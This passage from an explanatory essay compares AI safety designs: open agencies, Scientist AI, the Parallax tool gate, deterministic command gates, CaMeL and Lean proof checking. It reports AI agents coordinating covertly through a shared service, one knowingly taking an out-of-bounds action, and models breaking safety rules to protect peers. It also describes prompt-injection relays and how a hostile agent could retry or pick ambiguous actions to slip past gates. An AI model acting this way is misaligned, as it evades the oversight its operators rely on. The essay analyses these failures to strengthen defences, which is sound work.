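Drexler favoured scoring the models that give advice only on what their plans would achieve if the client accepted them, the kind of scoring that put the honest timber plan first. He acknowledged in 2019 that competition for users may lead developers to reward appealing advice instead.

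Drexler claims that open agencies let people use very capable AI, including for work on AI safety, before anyone has found a reliable way to align it. He does not claim that open agencies make the world safe, since incompetent or malicious people could still build something dangerous.

### Components that fail together

Drexler's analysis of collusion concerns systems that have to coordinate. Two critics can also miss the same fault without coordinating, because their developers trained them on much of the same text by similar methods.

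Suppose each of three critics misses 10 per cent of serious faults. If their misses are independent, all three overlook the same fault one time in a thousand. If instead half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three overlook about 5 per cent of serious faults, fifty times as many. Adding a hundred more critics with the same blind spot would barely help. The designer may have the blind spot too, in which case its mistakes will be concentrated among the faults the critics miss.

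There is also evidence that AI systems can coordinate when nobody wants them to. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, discuss a security evaluation in which OpenAI intended its agents to work independently. The agents found they could leave notes for one another in a shared software service and went on to divide up tasks. One recognised that an action was out of bounds but went ahead, partly on the ground that its peers were doing it. Lu and Bengio also mention peer preservation, in which models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. A critic with that tendency might protect a faulty designer even though it gains nothing.

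These agents were alike and could see one another's work, and none of them had the job of exposing the others. Their behaviour therefore fits Drexler's account of when collusion is easy, but it still counts against his claim that designers can readily avoid collusion. Limited communication is one of his main safeguards, and the agents got round it by using a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose.

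Drexler proposes addressing the problem of similar components by making them differ more in their training, information and objectives. He also considered what developers could do if they had only one kind of powerful system and did not trust it. He suggested that they return to early copies of it and have diverse systems compete to produce a learning program with the shortest possible description, which would leave little room for hidden knowledge or purposes. This method has not been tested. A more practical answer for the water plant is to include checks that are not AI models, since a laboratory test for arsenic does not share the models' blind spots.

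### Plans that people cannot judge

Yudkowsky's objection that a written plan is already an action applies here too, because the council may approve a plan it does not understand. Drexler expects people to judge the plan itself, with help from critics, rather than follow how a model arrived at it. He also expects them to reject poorly explained plans. A plan must also be specific enough for other systems to carry out, so it cannot remain a pattern of numbers inside a model.

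A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* replied that any sensible single agent would also write out its plans, and that written plans are not enough unless people also examine the model's internals. The first point is fair, but a single agent can write one plan and follow another, whereas a purchasing system given only the written plan and a limited budget has no secret version to follow.

Critics help most when they can reduce a dispute to something people can check. A councillor can see that one test well is too few without understanding groundwater chemistry. If the designer and the critic disagree about something no one on the council can follow, the council must again guess which of them to believe.

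Small steps offer some protection in such cases, but only against harm that shows up early and that people can undo. A treatment process that slowly corrodes the town's old lead pipes could meet every deadline and pass every test at the plant, and still poison people a year after the final payment.

### A competitor in a hurry

A company might decide that critics and councils take too long, and give one agent the whole job. Drexler answers by distinguishing tactics from strategy. He accepts that competition will push people to hand decisions to AI where speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading. But a plan that runs for years leaves people time to choose, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could instead offer them an excellent set of options. People can also approve fast responses in advance, as American nuclear planners do. An organisation should therefore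 lose little by having people make its strategic choices.

This is plausible for a water plant, where the law and the size of the investment slow everything down anyway, but it describes the market as a whole poorly. Drexler argued in 2019 that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over a collection of services. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio observed that the world is demanding and building agents with goals. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program usually wants a working program rather than a set of proposals and criticisms.

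Drexler also expects that by the time anyone can build a dangerous superintelligent agent, other people will have equally capable services for planning and security, and more resources. But he acknowledges in his 2019 report that the same services could help people build dangerous agents, and in *The Open Agency Model* he concedes that stopping them may take human coordination that is hard to achieve. For example, building a water plant through an open agency would not protect a town from a company that doesn't use one.

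### Scientist AI: a model with no goals

Drexler's arrangement does not depend on any one component's goals. But if a proposer can be as capable as any existing model, it can also be as misaligned, and the critics, budgets and small steps have to contain it. Bengio would rather build a model without goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed such a model, Scientist AI, which explains observations and answers questions with probabilities. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to develop it. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compared such a system to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without preferring any outcome.

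Bengio thinks current models pick up unintended goals from two sources. They learn to imitate human writing, which reflects human drives such as self-preservation, and further training then rewards them for outputs that have the desired effect on people or the world. Scientist AI is an attempt to remove both sources.

To deal with imitation, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes relabeling the training data. Direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code would count as facts, and everything else would be labeled as something somebody said. If a supplier claims that a pump is safe, the data would record that the supplier said so and leave open whether it is true. The central component, called the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model first learns which words are likely to come next.

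LawZero requires consequence-invariance, which means that training must not depend on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A system trained on the accuracy of its live forecasts could learn to do the same. The Predictor trains only on a fixed set of existing data, so training does not reward it for steering events.

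LawZero plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail, which makes it a gate. Before an answer or an agent's action goes out, the Predictor estimates the chance of certain harms with and without that answer or action, and a surrounding program blocks it if the difference is too large. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the difference in log-odds. Suppose that confirming a recipe for a toxin would raise the chance of a poisoning from 1 per cent to 30 per cent. The odds would rise from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42, so the log-odds would rise by about 3.7, the natural logarithm of 42. If the threshold is 0.1, the program withholds the answer.

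### Why this is a stronger demand than separation

LawZero describes agency as a combination of affordances (roughly, what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence. Separation limits only the affordances. An engineer can check that limit by examining permissions and network connections, regardless of which model the system uses. Scientist AI must also lack goals. That depends on what training has produced inside the model, so an engineer cannot check it by examining permissions.

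If LawZero succeeds, its approach would also bring a larger benefit than separation. Separation still lets a misaligned proposer influence people through its answers, but a model that prefers no outcome has no reason to slant them. Bengio and Cohen's group also argued that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, because its training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the model closer to it. That would give some support to Zaibc's hope that danger need not grow with intelligence, though for a different reason.

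Most of the evidence so far is mathematical. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would carry too high a risk of harm even behind its guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the limit would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

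Bengio has used the game of Go to explain why *R* should be tiny. If only one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves, random play wins with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. A Predictor that steers people towards disaster despite their resistance would also need a long series of well-chosen answers, so it should be similarly rare. But developers have trained Go programs to win, and some beat the best human players. Rarity therefore doesn't protect against such a Predictor if training pushes towards it, so the argument depends heavily on *C*. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect a small *C*, chiefly that nothing in training rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C* without proving it.

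*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. Rewarding true answers in training can still produce an agent that is dishonest in situations unlike its training. As a partial remedy, the Predictor must explain its answers through plain statements and estimate the probability of each, so a misleading explanation should create inconsistencies that training penalises. Bengio and colleagues accept that this might not reach beliefs the model cannot put into words. When asked at his 2025 talk which part might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the statements drift from their ordinary meanings inside the model. He had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out.

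A reader commenting on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggested that a powerful enough system will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that mismatches between its picture of the world and reality could act like persistent goals, even if nobody gave it any. The 2025 proposal includes asking the system for predictions about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no influence. That should prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, but it only changes how the model is questioned, so it cannot confirm that training produced a model without goals.

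Experiments will have to settle much of this, and they are at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for relabelling the data but do not supply a finished algorithm. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating the core components. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It had raised about $35 million by the time of Bengio's interview with Wiblin, whereas a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

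Even a successful Predictor would still need separation around it, because the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, prompt injection or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that he intends to build such an agent, which would ask the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely and choose actions accordingly. He believes similar guarantees will hold for this agent, but *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts the same kind of alignment failures that affect other agents. The guardrail could also fail if an untrusted agent looks for harmful actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe.

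Lu and Bengio treat Scientist AI and outside controls as complementary. In one example, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new security flaw. In their wider design, that estimate is only one piece of evidence, alongside permission checks and independent verification. The software around the agent can still send the decision to a person.

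## Parallax: a gate between an agent and its tools

People can already put permission checks around an agent, as Lu and Bengio recommend. *Parallax*, which the independent researcher Joel Fokou published in April 2026, describes a personal AI agent that people can install on their own computers. A gate checks every action the agent proposes before a tool carries it out.

Most agents receive their safety rules as instructions in the prompt. Fokou objects that the model processes those rules the same way it processes a malicious email, so an attacker who gains control of the model also gets past the rules. Fokou therefore assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and tries to keep the rest of the system secure. Provos and colleagues made the same assumption about OpenSSH's unprivileged process.

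### From request to action

Suppose the owner of the building firm asks the assistant to delete the firm's price quotes from 2019 and email the accountant a list of what it deleted.

The language model runs in its own process, which cannot access files or run commands. That process can connect only to the company that supplies the model and to a second process, the engine, which holds the tools. To delete a quote, the model must send the engine a request that names the action and the file. Each time the program starts, the model's process tries to write a file, read a known file and open a forbidden connection, and the program will not run if any attempt succeeds.

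Fokou also hides most of the tools from the model at first. The model starts with a single tool that loads the others in groups, so an assistant that is only summarising a letter never needs to load the tools for deleting files. This should prevent some accidents, but it does little against a hostile model, which can load any group.

Inside the engine, a validator called Shield decides on each request, starting with its most predictable checks. Fixed rules allow a request, deny it or pass it on, depending on the kind of action and the files involved. For example, they immediately allow reading a file in the work folder and deny reading a stored password. If the rules pass a request on, Shield compares it with 37 hand-written patterns of dangerous behaviour and runs a small classifier trained to recognise prompt injection. Either check can block the request.

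Some doubtful requests then go to a different language model from the agent's own. This model receives the proposed action but not the conversation that led to it, which makes the model harder for the agent to persuade. As a last resort, Shield asks the user. If the user does not answer within five minutes, or if any check crashes, Shield blocks the action.

Some actions are harmful only because of the data involved. When the engine reads a file, it attaches a sensitivity label to the contents, and anything the agent later writes from those contents is supposed to carry the same label. If the assistant tried to include the firm's bank details in its email to the accountant, Shield could block the email even though the assistant is allowed to read files and send emails. The engine assigns labels by file location and recognisable patterns, so a sensitive remark in an ordinary letter would probably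 get none. A paraphrase is also much harder to follow than a copied file.

Finally, the engine saves a copy of a file before deleting or overwriting it. If the deleted 2019 folder turns out to contain a contract still in force, the owner can restore the contract. By default the engine keeps up to a hundred copies for up to thirty days, so if the assistant deleted 300 quotes one at a time, the owner presumably couldn't restore the earliest ones. The engine also can't recall an email that has been sent.

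### What Fokou takes on trust

All of this depends on the engine, which Fokou calls the sole trusted component. The design assumes that no attacker can alter the engine's compiled code, the computer it runs on or the process that delivers updates. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to test completely. Fokou's program is a single 80-megabyte file, and the engine includes browser automation and a web server, so the engine is far from meeting that condition.

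Shield also checks the command that runs a script but not the script itself, which leaves open the gap that *Kairos* identified. Fokou deliberately excludes the case in which the agent persuades the user to do something harmful by hand. A gate on tools cannot prevent this, and much of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky was about that case.

### What the strictest setting costs

Fokou first tried the attacks on complete agents running three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models themselves refused every harmful request, with or without Shield, so these trials could not show whether Shield worked. They give some support to the view that a gate is unnecessary, at least for well-trained models facing familiar attacks. Fokou regards the gate as a safeguard in case a model's training fails, and found that one much smaller model complied with harmful requests.

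To test the gate itself, Fokou left out the model and sent requests straight to Shield, as if they came from a fully compromised agent. The 280 adversarial cases fell into nine categories, including direct malicious instructions, instructions hidden in documents, disguised commands, misuse of several tools in sequence, and attacks on the validator. Shield's default setting blocked 277 of the adversarial cases, or 98.9 per cent, and none of 50 legitimate actions. Its strictest setting blocked all 280 adversarial cases, but it also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, or 36 per cent.

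By default, seven common kinds of action, including writing files and sending email, skip the small classifier and go to the second language model. The strictest setting runs the classifier on every action. The classifier's developers had trained it on examples of prompt injection, which look quite different from the file contents and emails that agents produce, and it made 14 of the 18 mistaken refusals. The second model made the other four, and might not repeat them on another run.

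This is a very poor trade for ordinary office work. If one action in a thousand is harmful and these rates hold, the default setting would let through about one of the 100 harmful actions in every 100,000. The strictest setting would stop that one too, but it would also refuse about 36,000 legitimate actions. An owner would probably turn the setting off after that many refusals, and Fokou compares the setting to overzealous antivirus software. It might still be worth having for a system that rarely needs to act and whose actions can't be undone.

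The default results probably overstate how well the gate works. Only 50 legitimate actions were tested, and a gate that wrongly refused 6 per cent of such actions would still allow all 50 about one time in 22. More importantly, Fokou's testing showed that the original rules failed to protect some password and system files. Fokou added rules to close these gaps, along with 17 new patterns, before obtaining the published figures. That is a sensible way to improve a gate, but the 98.9 per cent therefore partly measures how well Fokou repaired known gaps. New attacks devised by someone else would be a better test.

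Fokou also says that the system would remain safe with only the fixed rules, the patterns and the classifier. Shield stopped all 280 attacks, but those checks stopped only 206 of them. The second language model stopped 73 and a simulated human reviewer stopped one. So the claim holds only if Shield refuses everything it would normally send to the second model, which would also block many legitimate requests.

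*Sovereign Agentic Loops* describes a comparable gate for cloud-computing systems. In testing, its fixed policy stopped 93 per cent of unsafe requests and a consistency check stopped the rest, with a typical delay of only 12 milliseconds. But the consistency check compares each action with the model's own justification and its own understanding of the situation, so a misaligned model could presumably write a justification that fits.

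### How many tries does a hostile proposer need?

At Parallax's default miss rate of 1.1 per cent, a harmful proposal gets through about once in 91 attempts, since 1 ÷ 0.011 ≈ 91. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful proposals gets through is

1 − 0.989ⁿ

This reaches 50 per cent when *n* is about 63. The second language model usually decides in about two seconds, so an agent could make 63 attempts in a little over two minutes.

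The figure of 63 is rough because it rests on only three misses. Even if the 280 cases were a random sample of attacks, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate between about 0.2 and 3.1 per cent. An attacker would then need between about 20 and 300 attempts for an even chance of getting one through.

Independence is also only an assumption. Shield's fixed rules produce the same result for the same request every time, so a proposer gains nothing by repeating a denied request. But if it finds a harmful request that the rules allow, it can make that request repeatedly.

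A bigger problem is that 98.9 per cent is an average over cases that Fokou chose. If *mᵢ* is the chance that case *i* gets through the gate, the test estimates the average of *mᵢ* over all 280 cases. A proposer that chooses its own cases needs only one with a high *mᵢ*. The gate blocked 277 of Fokou's cases and let three through, so a proposer that began with one of those three would have succeeded on its first attempt. Adding a thousand easily blocked cases to the test would raise the score to 99.8 per cent without making the gate safer.

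In all three misses, the second language model had to judge an ambiguous action without knowing its context. Fokou withheld that context to protect the second model from manipulation, so a clever agent could look for actions that seem harmless out of context instead of relying on luck alone to find the weak cases.

One remedy is to give refusals consequences, as the OpenSSH monitor does. Shield evaluates each action separately, so 62 refusals do not change how it evaluates the next request. If the engine instead suspended the agent after three refusals and called the owner, the chance that a harmful request got through before the suspension would be only about 3.3 per cent, assuming a 1.1 per cent miss rate and independent attempts. But this works only if the gate rarely refuses honest requests. At the strictest setting, an honest agent would reach its third refusal after about eight actions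 on average.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the model

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, reject miss rates altogether. They note that an attack that works only 5 per cent of the time is still unacceptable if one success can expose a password. They also argue that training cannot solve the problem, because instructions and untrusted documents reach the model as one stream of text, and an attacker can imitate whatever features the model uses to tell them apart.

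Their alternative, the Command Gate, accepts only a fixed list of action types, such as sending an email with a given recipient, subject and body. A function σ takes the action, its details and its context, including who the user is and how sensitive the data are, and returns either *allow* or *deny*. A separate program turns an allowed request into a real command. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem is that if σ is deterministic, uses no language model and decides on every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside the list or that σ denies.

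The proof is very short. Every route to a tool passes through σ, and σ opens the route only when it returns *allow*. The result is still useful because it holds however intelligent or hostile the model is, and however many times the model retries. This is the best support so far for Zaibc's claim that capability can grow without authority growing too. But the result covers only harm that σ forbids, and only while the boundary leaves no other route to the tools. In the summer of 2026, several test environments failed to block other routes.

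Shield does not fully meet the theorem's conditions because it leaves some decisions to the second language model, where all three misses happened. Fokou could remove that model, but would then need a fixed rule for every action it now judges. Fatmi (2026) openly accepts this limitation in *Faramesh*. Fatmi's gate does not consider whether the agent's intention is correct. Fatmi argues that trying to enforce this would undermine the guarantee that identical requests always receive identical decisions.

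So a designer has to choose between fixed rules, which nobody can break but which may miss a harm, and judgment, which may catch that harm but will sometimes be wrong.

Even a tiny policy is harder to write correctly than it looks. *Agenra* gives the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The policy lists one permission to delete B, followed by one permission to delete A, and the gate uses the first permission that fits. Suppose somebody loosens the policy by extending the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the first permission, and the remaining one does not cover B. The change therefore blocks a legitimate task, and it also lets the agent delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

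The gate in this example works perfectly. *Agenra* includes a tool that checks whether a revised policy still allows every task the old one did. In a test on 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. But preserving old tasks does not ensure that a revision forbids the right things. Bhattarai and Vu likewise say their boundaries are necessary for preventing unauthorised actions but not sufficient for overall safety, because someone authorised to send emails can send a harmful one.

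### When permitted actions add up to harm

Raj warned that steps that are each permitted can together cause harm, and a gate can prevent some of that harm. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a gate can enforce by monitoring a program's actions and halting the program before a violation. One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, even though each action is permitted on its own. To enforce this rule, a gate only needs to record whether the program has read a file.

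Schneider proved that a policy must meet three conditions for such a gate to be able to enforce it:

1. The policy judges each run of the program separately. If *S* is the set of all possible runs, the program complies exactly when every run *r* in *S* passes some test *p*(*r*).
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing the program does later can put it right.
3. A run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

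Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties because they require that some particular bad thing never happens. The conditions are necessary but not always sufficient, because there are safety properties that no such gate can enforce.

Rules about who may open which file meet all three conditions. A rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever does not, because at any moment the person waiting might still get it. Adding a maximum waiting time turns this rule into a safety property, but a gate cannot prevent the deadline from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's result to account for events that a monitor can observe but not prevent.

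Rules about what people can infer from a program's behaviour may fail the first condition. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that schedules meetings. The assistant is allowed to tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is busy on Monday and free all day on Tuesday. The assistant offers Tuesday morning if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Tuesday afternoon if it is a confidential job interview. Both offers are accurate and permitted, but a colleague who has noticed the pattern can work out from an afternoon offer that the user has an interview.

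Pandey and colleagues express the rule by comparing two runs, *r* and *r′*. Let *L* be the request, *D* the free and busy times, and *O* the offer. The rule is then:

if *L*(*r*) = *L*(*r′*) and *D*(*r*) = *D*(*r′*), then *O*(*r*) = *O*(*r′*)

A single run can never break this rule, because there is no second offer to compare with its own. So a gate that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no violations. Making the gate more intelligent doesn't help. When Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to approve the actions in such a case one by one, the models approved nearly all of them. The same models recognised the violation when given the two runs together. None of the six existing guard systems the researchers surveyed compares runs.

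A developer could test for the problem by rerunning the assistant with a different reason for Monday's appointment and checking whether the offer changes. Because a language model's answers vary by chance, this would take many repetitions and still give only statistical evidence. A gate can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the developer wants, such as blocking every offer once the assistant has read the reason, but that would also block many innocent offers. The simplest solution is least privilege, which here means giving the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy times.

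Many harmful combinations, however, occur within a single run, and a gate that keeps a sufficient record of earlier actions can catch them. Pandey and colleagues ran an agent 60 times on a task in which individually permitted disclosures could together exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the combined disclosures prevented every violation. Parallax's labels do something similar for sensitive files. They would not help with the calendar, because the offer contains no sensitive data for a label to track.

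In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided every type of violation that Pandey and colleagues tried. That is encouraging, but it is evidence that the model behaved well, not that a gate protected anyone.

### CaMeL and the price in usefulness

Parallax's validator receives an action without the conversation that led to it. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead tries to stop untrusted text from influencing the choice of actions. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails and other untrusted material and extracts the information the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of information came from and who may read it, and applies the policy before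 each tool call.

Suppose the owner of the building firm asks the assistant to pay the latest timber invoice. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and requests the payment. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay somebody else as well, the program stays the same, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the invoice. The invoice could still contain a false account number, so CaMeL also needs a policy on where account numbers may come from.

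Fokou criticises two-model designs for letting the privileged model both reason and act. This seems unfair to CaMeL, since its interpreter calls the tools and can block a call.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks, with comparable task performance. Later measurements suggest a larger loss of performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five language models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. With CaMeL protecting each agent, the share of tasks completed was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than for the same agents without it. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

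Bhattarai and Vu propose that a good gate should reduce task success by less than 10 per cent and wrongly block less than 5 per cent of actions. CaMeL misses the task-success target here, even with the strongest models. Parallax's default setting meets the blocking target on Fokou's small sample, but its strictest setting wrongly blocks far more than 5 per cent.

Most of CaMeL's failures occurred because the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If the timber invoice referred to a separate credit note, an ordinary agent could fetch it. A CaMeL agent could do so only if its program already covered that case. Stronger models anticipate more of these cases, which probably explains why they lose less performance under CaMeL. If that continues, separation should cause fewer of these failures as models improve.

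Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each model to measure the benefit. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36.1 and 24.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test found a drawback and no benefit for that model. The researchers warn against relying on a model's own resistance, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested.

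The few attacks that still succeeded show another way separately safe parts can fail together. When one agent passes a task to another, the receiving agent treats the message as its user's request. In one test, the first agent retrieved a database entry containing a hidden instruction, and a coordinating agent included the text in its message to a third. The third agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction as if it came from the user and acted on it, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

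Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately, so that text from a database can never become part of an instruction. No attack in the test succeeded against the new version. Its completion rate on the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's on average, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

Having a complete program in advance also lets software check some policies that Schneider's gates cannot enforce. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a rule that a security assistant must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. A gate that checks individual actions can never establish that an open ticket breaks this rule, because the assistant might still close it later. But their software can examine every path through the assistant's program before it runs, and reject the program if any path leaves a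 ticket open. Schneider's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to mechanisms that have no information about a program's future steps. The software has to simplify loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

CaMeL offers much less protection if the privileged model is misaligned. The design keeps outsiders from rewriting the program, but a misaligned model would write a harmful program itself. Only the policies on individual tools could then block it, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without such policies.

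## Machine-checked proofs: where a simple checker is enough

A misaligned model can defeat CaMeL by writing a harmful program, because nobody has a general test that distinguishes harmful programs from useful ones. Mathematicians do have a general test for whether a proof is valid. If every step is written out in a formal language, a small program can check that each step follows from the earlier ones and reject the proof if any does not. This checker examines only the proof, so its answer is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a lucky guess or a model trying to mislead people.

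### What the kernel checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematics that a computer can check. They usually build proofs with tactics, which are programs that search for the next steps. A tactic has to produce a complete proof in Lean's basic language, and a separate program called the kernel checks that proof. The tactic can therefore be complicated and full of mistakes without putting the result at risk. According to *What is the kernel?*, the kernel's core operations are inferring the type of each expression (what kind of thing it is), carrying out calculations, and testing whether two expressions are equal by definition.

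Suppose an earlier theorem establishes that every number divisible by 4 is even. Lean treats this theorem as a function that takes a number and a proof that 4 divides it, and returns a proof that the number is even. To prove that 12 is even, the prover applies the function to 12 and a proof that 4 divides 12. The kernel checks that each input has the right type. If the prover instead supplies a proof that 3 divides 12, the types do not match and the kernel rejects the proof.

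Let *K*(*s*, *p*) be the kernel's verdict on a statement *s* with a proposed proof *p*. If Lean's logic is sound and the kernel implements it correctly, the following holds for every *p*:

if *K*(*s*, *p*) = accept, then *s* follows from the axioms

"Every *p*" includes anything a hostile model could write, so the prover's motives don't affect whether an accepted proof is valid. Repeated attempts don't help a hostile model either, because if *s* does not follow from the axioms, no acceptable *p* exists. By contrast, an agent that keeps trying will probably get a harmful request past Parallax's gate.

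### Slow to find, quick to confirm

The kernel can be much simpler than the prover because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If you try the primes in order, the first 22 fail, and then 83 goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. A cleverer solver might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and skip the search. You can check the answer without knowing which method the solver used. If the two primes had 300 digits each, trying every prime would take longer than the age of the universe, but a computer could still multiply them in a fraction of a second.

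Suppose the building firm's assistant proposes merging three crews into two, and predicts a saving of £60,000 a year. Judging this proposal well may be harder than writing it. The owner can add up the wages, but the saving also depends on whether the best foreman resigns, how many jobs finish late and which customers notice. The owner can't work these out step by step from the firm's records. Waiting a year won't settle the matter either, because the owner will never see how the firm would have done with three crews.

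### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and within a finite time the fluid's speed grows without limit although its total energy stays finite. The breakdown happens in a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks. This establishes statements C and D in the official description of the problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize in 2000.

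OpenAI assigned some groups of AI agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. The agents could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

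The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. Reading one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would take a person more than ten months. Nobody needs to read them to check the proof, because its validity does not depend on what the agents told one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check instead of taking the company's word for the mathematics.

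The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to approximate solutions to certain optimisation problems, is an even clearer case. OpenAI released it in October with hundreds of other results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that the proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Because Lean can check the proof, nobody has to understand it to establish that the theorem is true, whereas it would be reckless to approve Yudkowsky's DNA sequence without understanding it.

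The same release also shows the risk of relying on ordinary mathematical writing. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that two others used. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised to add more Lean versions to the many already in the release. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) warns that some of the results still without a Lean version "could have issues".

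### Half of what Yudkowsky hoped for

In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He said this would offer a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world. He was hopeful largely because the prover might be a shallow system that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns, and might never understand mathematics deeply enough to become dangerous.

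The kernel's guarantee is stronger in one respect, since it holds even if the prover is brilliant and hostile. But it covers only the proof. OpenAI's agents ran code for days, and a misaligned agent could have used that time to attack the computers around it. The kernel could not have stopped this, so OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation, which form an ordinary boundary. Also, nobody knows of a theorem whose proof alone would do what Yudkowsky wanted from a pivotal act.

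### A true theorem with the wrong meaning

Someone who asks for a factorisation of 8,051 but forgets to require factors greater than 1 can be given 1 × 8,051, which is correct but useless. Formal mathematics has the same problem. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that redefines addition of whole numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the statement now means 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's ordinary checks flagged nothing, and its commands for displaying the theorem still printed "1 + 0 = 0".

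The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, including unreviewed proofs by AI. For possibly malicious proofs, it recommends Comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file with the statement but no proof, and the prover submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox, then confirms outside the sandbox that the statement and every definition it depends on match the challenge exactly. It also checks the proof with the kernel and, in its strictest setting, with several independently written kernels. Rute's trick fails here because the challenge file uses normal addition.

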